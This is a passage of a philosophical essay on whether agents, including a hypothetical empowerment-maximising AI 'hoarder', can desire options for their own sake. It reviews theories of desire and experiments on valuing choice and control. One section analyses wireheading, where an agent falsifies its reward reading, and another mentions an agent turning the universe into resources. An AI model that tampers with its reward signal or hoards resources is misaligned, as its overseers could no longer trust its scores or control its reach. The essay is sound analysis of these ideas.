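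Wentworth and Lorell also ask whether a mind needs final goals at all. They suggest building an agent that just avoids interfering with what most goals require, whoever's goals they are. Discussing the proposal, one reader predicted that such an agent would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots. The reply was that it would do so only where this didn't interfere with other plans, and that it would leave the batteries where others could easily use them.

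The reader and the authors seem to have different desires in mind. The reader's agent, like the hoarder, wants useful things for itself, while the authors' agent wants them to be available to whoever has a use for them, so the goals that make them useful belong to others. The second desire could also be final, and it would be much easier to live with. If Brenda had it, she would lend her savings to anyone with a leaking roof, which the hoarder would do only if the loan left it with more options.

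## Which theories of desire would count it as a desire

Whether the hoarder wants anything, and whether Brenda's attachment to her licence is a desire or just a habit, depends partly on what a desire is. The hoarder acts as if it wanted open options, but that may not be enough for a desire, since a thermostat also acts as if it wanted a warm room. Philosophers have tied desire to trying to get a thing, to being pleased by it, to seeing some good in it and to a kind of learning.

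### Trying to get it

On the most common theory, a desire is a disposition to act. Robert Stalnaker and Michael Smith are among its defenders. On the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates with Smith, a person wants something if she is disposed to do whatever she believes is likely to bring it about. She can want it without acting on it now, as when a woman lying in bed wants a mango and would fetch one if it were less trouble.

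By this standard, the hoarder wants its doors to stay open, provided its predictions about them count as beliefs. It waits at the hub and would free a jammed door if it could. The desire is also final, because the hoarder doesn't keep the doors open to get anything else.

A hoarder that already has its options can still want its doors to be open at the next step, just as Brenda can want to have her licence next year. Neither of them has that yet, so both desires are compatible with the principle that nobody can want what she already has. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires*, report that philosophers have commonly accepted some such principle since Plato, though a few reject it.

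A more serious objection is that the theory counts as desires some dispositions that aren't. Warren Quinn imagined Radioman, who is disposed to turn on every radio he comes across but gets no pleasure from this and can give no reason for it (Pober 2024, *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*). Quinn thought that such a man doesn't want to turn on radios. If Quinn is right, the hoarder may not want open doors either, and the same goes for Brenda if she renews out of inertia.

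Döring and Eker defend a broader version of the action theory. As Lauria and Deonna summarize it, Döring and Eker argue that Radioman would be no easier to understand if he thought well of turning on radios, since that opinion would be just as puzzling. They suggest that he lacks the wider dispositions that go with wanting, such as a disposition to make long-term plans. The hoarder fits this theory better because it compares whole futures. Brenda does too, if she budgets for the fee and rings the authority when the form is late. If she wouldn't notice that the form hadn't arrived, she probably has only a routine rather than a desire.

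### Being pleased to have it

Galen Strawson holds that to want something to be the case is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case and displeasure when it seems not to be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks that a mental state can't be about anything without consciousness, and that pleasure and displeasure are the conscious states most closely linked to desire. He also thinks we can conceive of creatures that have these feelings but no disposition to act, and that such creatures would seem to have desires.

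Brenda easily counts as having the desire, since she would be upset to lose her licence. Her pleasure helps explain her desire but is not what she wants, as in Skorupski's reading of Mill.

If desire requires feeling, a score of 0.8 alone does not give the hoarder a desire. *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014) distinguishes liking a reward from learning from it, and suggests that rewards may trigger liking only when they become conscious. If so, an agent could score options and learn from rewards without liking anything.

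But Strawson's theory may explain desire and pleasure in the wrong order. According to *Pleasure and Desire*, most philosophers explain pleasure in terms of desire, as an experience that one wants to have or to continue. If they are right, we would have to know what the hoarder wants before we could tell whether it feels pleasure.

People can also want things that give them no pleasure. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *In Praise of Desire* cites research suggesting that people can badly want addictive drugs that they neither enjoy nor expect to enjoy. Some compulsive savers may want money in this way. Strawson could still say that such a saver wants more money if it would distress him to stop accumulating it, but not if he felt nothing at the prospect of either continuing or stopping.

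### Seeing some good in it

On the simplest theory linking desire to goodness, to want something is to believe it is good. Brenda would then lose her final desire for options as soon as Tucker convinced her that they have no final value. Dennis Stampe and Graham Oddie hold instead that to want something is for it to *appear* good, and things can appear good to people who believe they aren't. Pober groups Sergio Tenenbaum's theory with theirs. On the appearance view, Brenda could accept Tucker's argument and keep her final desire for options.

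T. M. Scanlon appeals to reasons instead of goodness. He says that a person desires something, in one important sense, when the thought of it keeps occurring to her in a favourable light and her attention keeps turning to what seems to count in favour of it. This suggests that Brenda's desire for savings is probably instrumental if she keeps thinking about a week in Lisbon, but may be final if she keeps thinking about the fact that she *could* go.

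For most of the year, though, Brenda doesn't think about her licence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sketches how a follower of Scanlon could account for this: a person has a lasting desire for something if reasons for having it would tend to catch her attention. Brenda would have such a desire if a radio report of a plan to cancel the licences of everyone over seventy made her pay attention.

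On all these views, Brenda needs something like an answer to Anscombe's demand, though it doesn't have to be a good answer or one she could put into words. If she sees nothing good in having options, she doesn't want them, even if she protects them carefully. The hoarder ranks the hub above the rooms, but ranking it higher isn't enough to make the hub appear good to the hoarder.

Rats seem to want to get away from cats, but it is doubtful that anything appears good to a rat. If the theory is wrong about rats, we can't rely on what it implies about the hoarder. If its defenders reply that rats have some primitive sense of the good, they need to explain why the hoarder's ranking isn't an even more primitive one. Döring and Eker add that people can want to go to the kitchen for a drink without representing it as good in any way.

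Someone can also see the good in something without wanting it. A neighbour may see the appeal of Brenda's options and still let her own qualifications lapse without concern. In Lauria and Deonna's collection, Massin points out that someone can like cheesecake and not mind going without it, but that wanting something means being averse to not having it. By that test, Brenda wants options rather than merely liking them as the neighbour does.

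### Rewards and predictions of reward

Timothy Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) and Nomy Arpaly and Schroeder's *In Praise of Desire* (2014) treat action and pleasure as typical but inessential effects of desire. Both books identify final desires, which they call intrinsic, with states of the brain's reward system. In the definition Pober quotes, to have an intrinsic desire for P is "to constitute P as a reward".

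A reward in this sense is whatever triggers a certain kind of learning. If a pupil speaks up in class, gets a smile, and then speaks up more often without ever deciding to, the smile probably acted as a reward. The brain compares the reward it gets with the reward it expected. If the result is better than expected, the behaviour that led to it becomes more likely, and if it is worse, less likely.

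Things that merely predict a reward can also set off this learning signal. Pober describes an experiment in which monkeys got apple juice if they pressed the correct lever when a light blinked. At first, their dopamine cells became more active when the juice arrived. After training, the cells responded to the light instead of the juice, because the juice was no longer a surprise. The juice was still the reward and the light only predicted it, so on Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, the monkeys wanted the juice for its own sake but not the light.

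Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Three Faces of Desire* explains how Schroeder distinguishes intrinsic from instrumental desires. People desire a thing intrinsically if their representation of it can go on producing reward signals whether or not they still associate it with anything else. To find out whether Brenda has a final desire for her options, we would have to ask whether her representation of them could still produce those signals if she stopped associating them with anything else.

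### Twenty-two trials

A rule that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed in 1972 shows how a prediction fades. Rigoli (2026), in *On the origin of the reward function*, gives it as

V(t + 1) = V(t) + α × (R(t) − V(t))

Here V(t) is the learned value of a token on trial t, R(t) is the reward on that trial, and α is the learning rate.

Suppose α is 0.1 and a token has a value of 1 because it has always led to food. If the food stops, R is 0, and the token loses a tenth of its remaining value on each trial. Its value first falls below 10% of where it started after 22 trials, when it is 0.9²² ≈ 0.098. But if the token is itself a reward worth 1, R is still 1 when the food stops, and the token's value stays at 1 + 0.1 × (1 − 1) = 1 after every trial.

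This makes the question factual, but Brenda's case is hard to test because her money, like that of Allport's miser, still brings other rewards. To test it, we would need people who had lived for a long time with money that bought nothing.

The licence is an easier case to test, because it has led to nothing since she stopped work. But if each annual renewal is one trial and cuts the licence's value by a tenth, that value would take 22 years to fall below a tenth of its original level. If she stopped at sixty-five, about a quarter would remain at seventy-eight (0.9¹³ ≈ 0.25). Her continuing attachment could therefore be a prediction that hasn't fully faded.

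An experiment by Parkinson and colleagues shows how easy it is to mistake a stored prediction for a reward. Rats learned that a cue signalled sugar water. The researchers then gave them sugar water with a chemical that made them ill, which normally makes rats avoid the drink. The rats still pressed a lever that produced only the cue. Rigoli concludes that they valued the cue as an end.

The result suggests that the rats weren't pressing the lever to get sugar. But the cue may have kept the value it had gained, because making sugar unpleasant doesn't teach a rat that the cue leads to nothing. Rigoli reports that such cues gradually stop motivating animals that keep meeting them without a reward. By Schroeder's standard, a cue that stops motivating in this way was never an object of final desire.

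Schroeder thinks that things people first associate with rewards can become rewards themselves. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a baby whose mother is usually there when it gets a dry bottom and a full stomach comes to want her presence for its own sake. This resembles the process that Gay and Mill described. But Allport's evidence showed mainly that motives persist. In Schroeder's theory, whether the thing has become a reward also depends on whether it can still drive learning once it predicts no other reward.

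Options raise a further difficulty because they are more abstract than a light or a mother. Brenda's brain would have to represent something like being able to inspect a bridge and treat that as a reward. Rigoli regards it as an open question whether people acquire abstract ends this way. Someone who has learned to value traditional clothes and religious services might come to value tradition in general, and Brenda might similarly move from valuing her savings and her licence to valuing having options.

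B. F. Skinner thought that things paired with many kinds of reward, such as money, should become especially rewarding. That would fit Mill's suggestion that people become attached to money and power because these help them satisfy so many other desires. According to Rigoli, experiments have given Skinner's idea modest support at best.

### Wanting what turns out to be disappointing

Pober argues that Arpaly and Schroeder identify desire with the wrong part of the reward system. In one example, Homer remembers loving a chocolate bar as a child. He buys one and his mouth waters, but it tastes sickly. On their theory, he never wanted the bar, because it gave him no reward. He wanted a certain taste and was wrong about where to find it. Pober thinks Homer obviously wanted the bar. Desires must also be active before people get what they want, whereas the reward registers only when they get it.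 Pober therefore identifies desire with the reward system's expectation that something will be rewarding.

The two versions differ on the people who, in Simmel's account, expect money to make them happy and are bitterly disappointed. On Pober's version, they may have wanted money for its own sake until they had it, if their reward systems, and not just their opinions, led them to expect that having it would be rewarding in itself. On the original version, they had no such desire, because having money turned out not to be a reward.

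Both versions imply, oddly, that the hoarder has no desires, because it calculates the best course from a formula and learns nothing. A second hoarder that found the same course by trial and error might have a desire, although the two would behave identically from then on. The theory also implies that a creature unable to move or feel could want sunny days, as long as it could represent them and learn in the right way. Few people would have guessed that this is what wanting is, but Schroeder replies that we have to discover what desire is, as chemists had to discover what water is.

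The theory may also misclassify ordinary desires. A reviewer of *In Praise of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that it makes a hungry child's desire for a roll instrumental, because the desire serves an unconscious one to keep blood sugar and the like at the right level. Brenda's desire for options could likewise be instrumental, serving an unconscious desire for safety. The reviewer also doubts that all desires belong to the reward system, since some may come from judgements about what would be best. If so, Brenda could have a final desire for options even if her reward system did not respond to them.

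### The options or the number

Suppose a hoarder learns by trial and error from a score computed from its options. It might want either the options or a high score. We can't tell which from its behaviour while the score is accurate, so we need a case where the score doesn't match the options.

Imagine a switch at the hub that locks all three doors for good and makes the score read 1 at every later step. The true score of a hub with locked doors is 1/2. With the same discount rate of 0.9, the choices are worth:

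| | Leave the switch alone | Throw the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Judged by the score it will read | 8 | 0.8 + 9 = 9.8 |
| Judged by the options it will have | 8 | 0.8 + 4.5 = 5.3 |

An agent will throw the switch if it wants a high reading, but not if it wants actual options. The miser faced the same choice when his accountant offered him forged statements.

Computer scientists call it wireheading when an agent interferes with the measurement of its reward. The delusion box, a device that Ring and Orseau imagined in 2011, lets an agent control its own inputs. An agent that cares only about its inputs would use the device to feed itself the highest reward, whatever happened in the outside world.

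Other agents would refuse to change their goals. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) distinguishes "hedonistic" agents, which judge a future by the goals they would have in that future, from "realistic" agents, which judge it by their current goals. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) describes one way to build an agent that refuses. The agent predicts what each plan would lead to and scores the predictions with its present reward function, so it gains nothing by altering that function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves a similar result for agents that can rewrite themselves.

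The test works only if the agent understands the switch. An agent that has never tried the switch may leave it alone out of ignorance, and one that flips it may think the doors will stay open. How the agent raises its score also matters. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes tampering with a measurement from exploiting a badly chosen measure. An agent that collects a thousand useless lamps because each one raises its empowerment has exploited a bad measure, but it really can make all the patterns those lamps allow. An agent shows that it prefers the score to its options only if it knowingly gives up options to falsify the score.

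The reward theory doesn't imply that every such agent wants the score that drives its learning. Dopamine drives the monkey's learning, but Arpaly and Schroeder conclude that the monkey wants juice rather than dopamine, because its learning signal responds to a representation of juice. Similarly, if an agent's score comes from its own representation of which doors are open, the theory can count it as wanting open doors. If a separate program works out the score and passes on only the result, the agent may not represent its options at all, and then it more likely wants the score.

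### Four different conditions

None of the four theories rules out a final desire for options. On the action theory, such a desire is easy to have, and this is the only theory on which the hoarder clearly has it. On the pleasure theory, any creature that can feel pleased to have options or distressed to lose them can have the desire. On theories based on goodness or reasons, the agent must see something good in having options, or some reason to have them. On the reward theory, it depends on how the agent learns, which an observer could not discover just by watching an action such as Brenda filling in a form.

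Some philosophers combine the theories and say that a state is a desire if it has enough of the usual features. They would probably count Brenda's attachment to her options as a desire if she tries to keep them, would be upset to lose them and sees something good in having them. The hoarder has only the disposition to act, and these philosophers could reasonably disagree about whether that is enough.

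## Experiments on wanting money, choice and control beyond their use

Brenda pays her renewal fee without being sure that she will never need the licence. Psychologists and economists have tried to find out whether people will pay for choice or control when it can't get them anything else. Several have concluded that people value choice or control for its own sake.

To support the conclusion that someone wants an option for its own sake, an experiment has to show that she spends money or effort, or gives up something else she wants, to keep it. The option must also be unable to get her anything further, and she must know this. Otherwise she may be keeping it for later use or as insurance.

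Researchers also need to separate the desire to exercise choice from the desire to have options, though the two usually go together. A woman with the first desire may enjoy choosing from a menu and lose interest in it once she has ordered. Her brother, who has the second, may like knowing that the restaurant over the road is open even when he already has a pie in the oven. Brenda is more like the brother, and the hoarder had an extreme form of the same desire.

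### Tokens, points and chocolates

In *Effectiveness of Token-Rewards for Chimpanzees* (1936), John Wolfe described chimpanzees that worked for tokens they could put into a machine to get grapes. They preferred these to brass tokens that bought nothing, so they evidently cared about what a token could get them. But because the preferred tokens still bought grapes, this doesn't show whether the chimpanzees valued them as rewards in themselves or only as signs of a reward. To find out, Wolfe would have had to leave the machine empty for a long time and see whether the chimpanzees kept working.

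People can also be drawn to tokens in ways that don't serve them well. *Medium Maximization* (Hsee and colleagues, 2003) studied the pursuit of a "medium", such as points or money, that has no value in itself but can buy things that do. In one experiment, summarised in AcaWiki's *Medium maximization*, students could work six minutes for a gallon of vanilla ice cream or seven minutes for a gallon of pistachio. When the jobs instead earned points that bought the same ice creams, with more points for the longer job, more students chose the longer job.

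These students exchanged their points for ice cream as soon as they could, though choosing the longer job for more points may make them look like misers. Hsee and colleagues explain the effect as an illusion in which the larger number of points made the longer job look like a better deal than it was. Someone who wanted points as an end would be reluctant to spend them, and the experiment didn't test for that reluctance.

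Hsee and colleagues studied behavior closer to the miser's in *Overearning* (2013). People listened to pleasant music, which they could interrupt with bursts of harsh noise to earn chocolates. Afterwards they had a few minutes to eat what they had earned and had to leave the rest behind. When chocolates were easy to earn, people earned about eleven on average and ate about four.

People might reasonably earn a fifth or sixth chocolate in case they turned out to be hungrier than expected, but hardly an eleventh. They also knew the rule about leftovers, which prevented later use. Hsee and colleagues attribute the surplus to "mindless accumulation", which suggests that people weren't thinking about the rule while they earned. Aubrey Daniels' *Overearning* objects that the situation studied was too narrow to support such a general conclusion.

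As with Brenda, a reminder could help separate habit from desire. Suppose a message told each person when she had earned as many chocolates as she expected to eat. If most people then went back to the music, they would have been earning out of inertia. If they kept earning, they might want to have the chocolates, though they might also enjoy watching the pile grow.

### Doors that shrink

Shin and Ariely (2004), in *Keeping Doors Open*, designed a computer game in which people gave up earnings to keep options they rarely used. Three doors led to three rooms. Each click inside a room earned a few cents, though the amount varied, and moving to another room used up a click and earned nothing. For some players the doors always stayed open, but for others each click shrank the two doors they weren't using by a fifteenth of their full width, so a door vanished if it went unused for fifteen clicks.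 Clicking on a shrinking door restored it.

In the first experiment, 157 people had 100 clicks each. Players whose doors could vanish changed rooms 16.7 times on average, compared with 7.5 times for the others. All three rooms paid an average of 3 cents a click, so the most profitable plan was to pick one and stay there. Players with vanishing doors lost 14% of their potential earnings by moving around, while the others lost 8%. But nobody had told the players that the rooms were equally good, so it was sensible to keep a door open until they knew what its room paid.

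In the second experiment, which addressed this problem, some of the 105 players learned in advance that the three rooms paid the same on average and saw graphs of how the payments varied. Players with this information changed rooms less overall, but the threat of losing a door still made them change rooms more often.

This makes ignorance a much weaker explanation but doesn't rule it out. The players didn't know which graph belonged to which room, so someone who liked an occasional large payment had a reason to look around. With only seventeen or eighteen people in each of six groups, the experiment could also easily have missed a moderate effect of information on how people responded to the threat.

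Shin and Ariely also counted a plainly wasteful move, in which a player enters a room, clicks once and goes back. This uses three clicks to sample the room once more. Players with vanishing doors did this 0.36 times on average, compared with 0.07 for the others. The difference is real, but an average of 0.36 means that at least 64% of the players with vanishing doors never did it.

A third experiment gave 86 people 100 practice clicks and charged some of them 3 cents for every change of room, on top of the lost click. The threat of losing doors still raised the number of changes from 5.4 to 13.3. Shin and Ariely describe the charge as doubling the cost of moving, but the payments they list for this experiment average 10 cents a click, so the charge would have raised the cost by less than a third.

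The fourth experiment matters most for Brenda, because it separated losing an option from watching it disappear. The rooms now differed in average pay, at 2.5, 3 and 3.5 cents. Some of the 91 players could bring back a vanished door by pressing a button, which also took them straight into the room. The button was free for one group, cost 6 cents for another and cost 30 cents for a third.

| What happened to neglected doors | Average changes of room |
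|---|---|
| They stayed open | 6.1 |
| They vanished for good | 12.8 |
| They vanished, but came back free | 10.4 |
| They vanished, but came back for 6 cents | 13.0 |
| They vanished, but came back for 30 cents | 12.1 |

In Shin and Ariely's experiment, players who could press a button to restore vanished doors for free changed rooms significantly more often than players whose doors never vanished, and about as often as players who could lose a door for good. The first two groups had the same options, so people who wanted only to have options would have played both versions alike. Shin and Ariely conclude that the players were mainly averse to loss and had little desire for flexibility.

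The players could bring back a vanished option for free by pressing a button, yet they still made an effort to stop options vanishing. They never lost an option, so they apparently disliked the disappearance itself. Even if being averse to losing options is a way of wanting them, this behaviour does not seem to show that the players wanted the options.

Some players may still have cared about having options. Each group had only about eighteen people, and the difference between 10.4 and 12.8, though not statistically significant, is consistent with some desire for flexibility. A few players may also have distrusted the button or forgotten about it.

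Shin and Ariely offer further evidence that people become attached to their options. In their second experiment, players were four times as likely to give up first on the room they had explored less. This is weaker support than it seems, because someone who dislikes a room after two poor payments will leave it early, and so will have explored it less, whether or not she is attached to the other rooms.

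### Free choice for pigeons and hens

Experiments have also found a preference for choice in birds, which are less likely than students to worry about what an experimenter thinks of them. In *Freedom and knowledge*, Catania (1975) found that pigeons preferred having two lit keys they could peck for food to having only one. Goldsmith (2013), in *Choosing to Choose*, replicated the finding with hens. Each hen had one or two keys available, and every key gave three seconds of access to food on the same 20-second schedule, so a second key brought no extra food.

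In *Preference for Free Choice Over Forced Choice in Pigeons*, Catania and Sagvolden (1980) had pigeons peck at two white keys to enter either a free-choice or a forced-choice situation. Both situations had four lit keys, so a liking for more lights could not explain a preference between them. The free-choice situation had three green keys and one red key, and the forced-choice situation had one green key and three red keys. Pecking a green key could produce food after a fixed interval, but pecking a red key never did. The birds consistently favoured free choice.

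The free-choice side still had more green on it, and green meant food. The birds may have preferred that side more for the sight of several food signals than for the freedom to choose among them. But the strength of their preference didn't vary systematically with how far the colours controlled their pecking, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

Catania and Sagvolden suggest that a preference for free choice could be either learned or inherited. A pigeon may have learned that what it wants at the moment is more often available when it has a choice. Or pigeons that preferred free choice may have survived better, perhaps because a second source of food is useful when the first runs out. Either way, the birds would be following a rule of thumb that usually benefits them but doesn't in the experimental box.

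Such a rule of thumb is compatible with a final desire, since the origin of a desire doesn't settle what the bird wants now. But pecking rates don't show whether the bird still expects some advantage from having three green keys, and whether it likes having the keys or likes moving between them. A bird that always pecked the same key but still worked to have the other two lit would be more like Brenda.

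### Paying to keep control

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, paired people as principals and agents. A principal could choose a project and how much effort to put into it, or hand both decisions to the agent. Each principal stated the minimum effort she would require from the agent to hand over the decisions. At that level of effort, she should have been indifferent between keeping control and giving it up.

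Bartling and colleagues then turned the two alternatives into plain lotteries, with the same chances and payments, and asked the same people how much each lottery was worth to them. On average, people valued the lottery that came from handing over control about 17% more, though the two should have been worth the same to them if they cared only about the results. So they had been demanding a better prospect before they would give up control, and the large majority of them put some extra value on control.

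Overconfidence can't easily explain this, because the chance of success depended on a stated level of effort, not on anyone's skill. Insurance can't explain it either, since the people valuing the lotteries saw everything that control could bring them. But a principal's decision also affected what her agent earned, so some principals may have wanted power over their agents. Others may have disliked the prospect of being overruled by an agent. In a related experiment, Ernst Fehr and colleagues took that dislike to be the main reason people were reluctant to delegate.

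Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017), in *The intrinsic value of choice*, replaced the human agent with a computer program. Fifty people first practised choosing between pairs of coloured shapes. In some rounds a correct choice won £10, and in others a wrong one lost £10. The researchers told them to look for a rule, if there was one, but the outcomes were random. Next, people could choose for themselves or pay the program to choose for them. They knew its success rate and its fee.

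Participants used the adviser in only about 29% of rounds, though it was the better choice in half of them. In rounds where they could win money, they kept the choice for themselves 47% of the time when the adviser was better. When they would have done better on their own, they delegated only 5% of the time. Guessing at random in a round with money to win earns £5 on average, but the adviser's expected payoff had to reach £8.15 before the average participant was as likely to delegate as to choose alone. She was therefore giving up £3.15 to keep control.

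Overconfidence explained some of this premium. People thought they picked the right shape 57% of the time, and allowing for each person's estimate reduced the premium from £3.15 to £2.50. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues report that David Owens and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2014. People could bet on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question. Given their beliefs about their chances, they should have backed themselves 56.4% of the time, but they did so 64.9% of the time.

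The correction for overconfidence may be too small. People saw each pair of shapes before they decided whether to delegate, so someone who was 57% confident overall might have had a strong hunch about a particular pair. But this can explain only part of the result. Confidence in a choice between two shapes need never fall below 50%, because a participant who doubts one shape can pick the other. Someone who averages 57% could therefore be 75% sure about at most 27 or 28 pairs in a hundred. Yet more than half the time, the average participant would turn down an adviser worth £7.50, which is what her own choice is worth when she is 75% sure.

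Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues think people knew that control was costing them money, because people's estimates of how well they had delegated were accurate on average. However, a participant may know that she got about a quarter of these decisions wrong without realising that nearly all her mistakes were refusals to delegate. People's estimates were also only loosely correlated with their own performance (0.38 for losses and about 0.27 for gains).

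The researchers paid each person the average outcome of ten rounds, so her mistakes cost her only about 70 pence. Choosing for herself also gave her something to do, because people who delegated had to watch a message saying that the adviser was choosing. Over 120 rounds, relief from boredom may have been worth 70 pence to her.

Pleasure in choosing doesn't make the desire instrumental, but it suggests that these people wanted to exercise choice. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also cite studies in which people valued things they had picked themselves more than identical things someone else had picked for them. That gives people a reason to make choices but not to leave options unused.

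### Choosing between lotteries one likes equally

Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026), in *Choosing (not) to choose*, go further in removing any benefit from choosing well. They first had each person make ten choices between two lotteries. One lottery stayed the same, with a 25% chance of 600 points and a 75% chance of 1,600. The other gave equal chances of 600 points and a larger prize, which the researchers adjusted until the person seemed to like both lotteries equally. Each person then made ten decisions about whether to choose between those two lotteries herself, at various prices, or let an anonymous stranger choose for her.

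Somebody who likes both lotteries equally can't get a better one by choosing for themselves instead of letting the stranger choose. Yet 1,422 people recruited online were willing to pay an average of 67 points to choose, or 5% of the first lottery's average value.

People varied widely around that average. About 54% would pay to choose, 19% wouldn't pay either way, and 27% would pay to have the stranger choose. The last group fits Gerald Dworkin's view that having a choice could be a burden. The median person would pay only 12 points, and ten points were worth less than a penny. When Freundt and colleagues repeated the experiment with students in a laboratory, for higher stakes, the average was 43 points and the median was zero.

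People might have paid to choose as insurance against changing their minds. Freundt and colleagues point out that the people who kept the choice picked each lottery about half the time, but this doesn't rule out the insurance explanation. The choices would have split the same way if half of these people had come to prefer one lottery and half the other.

The first ten choices people made provide a better answer, because someone whose tastes shifted from minute to minute would have contradicted herself in them. About half the participants were highly consistent. Freundt and colleagues calculated that, for this half, choosing the better lottery could have added less than 1% to what the lotteries were worth. Yet these participants would pay 5.6% on average to choose.

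A further experiment, with 195 people, replaced the stranger with a coin toss. The average payment fell to 33 points. Among the 97 highly consistent people it was only 15, too small to distinguish from zero in a group of that size, whereas highly consistent people facing a stranger would pay 76. Much of what people paid therefore seems to have been to avoid having someone else decide.

Freundt and colleagues can't rule out that the payments came from a simple dislike of leaving things to chance, and some people may regard tossing a coin as a way of choosing. It is also unclear whether the payments reflect a stable trait. In one of the online groups, of 791 people, the payments were almost unrelated to answers on standard questionnaires about control and autonomy, including one about how much people want to be in control.

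This experiment is the most careful of those on choice, but it has little to do with keeping options open. The people who paid had to pick a lottery immediately, so they had two options only for a moment. An agent that wanted options as an end would be unlikely to pay for that moment unless it also cared about who made the choice.

### Objects that make more objects

Players of the online game *Little Alchemy 2* build up a large set of options with no money or other people involved. They start with four elements and combine them to make new objects, which they can combine in turn, up to a total of 720. In *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023) studied 29,493 players and found that they tried to make new objects and also favoured objects that would let them make many more. The second tendency disappeared in a version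 without recognisable objects, where players couldn't use their knowledge of the world to guess which objects might combine.

Brändle and colleagues interpret this as an intrinsic drive for empowerment. The large sample and the contrast between the two versions make it unlikely that the pattern is an accident. But the point of the game is to discover objects, and an object that combines with many others helps players discover more. A player with no interest in empowerment as an end would therefore favour it too.

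Making a new object also doesn't use up the old ones, so players never have to give up one set of options for another. We can't tell whether they would keep an object that was useful in principle if they knew they would never combine it with anything.

### Paying for an option one will leave unused

An experiment on having options could use parts of several of these designs. Researchers could ask people to choose between a mug and a pen, and keep only those who strongly prefer the mug. The researchers could then offer each of these people, for a small fee, the right to swap the mug for the pen at any time in the next month.

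The researchers would not need people to be certain they will never swap, because they could set the fee above any plausible insurance value. If a woman thinks there is a one in a hundred chance she will change her mind, and the pen would then be worth £5 more to her than the mug, the right to swap is worth about 5 pence as insurance. A fee of 20 pence would be four times that.

The right could lapse without notice, so that people wouldn't pay for it merely because they dislike seeing an option disappear. A computer could apply the same rule to everyone, so that no other person would be taking the decision away from them. The researchers should remind people each week that they probably won't use the right and let them cancel it for a partial refund, so that anyone paying out of inertia could easily stop.

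If some people still paid, pleasure in choosing would be a poor explanation, because after the first day their only choice would be whether to keep paying. They might be paying to feel secure about stationery, and the researchers would have to ask them about that. But they would be behaving much more like Brenda than people who pay to pick between two lotteries do.
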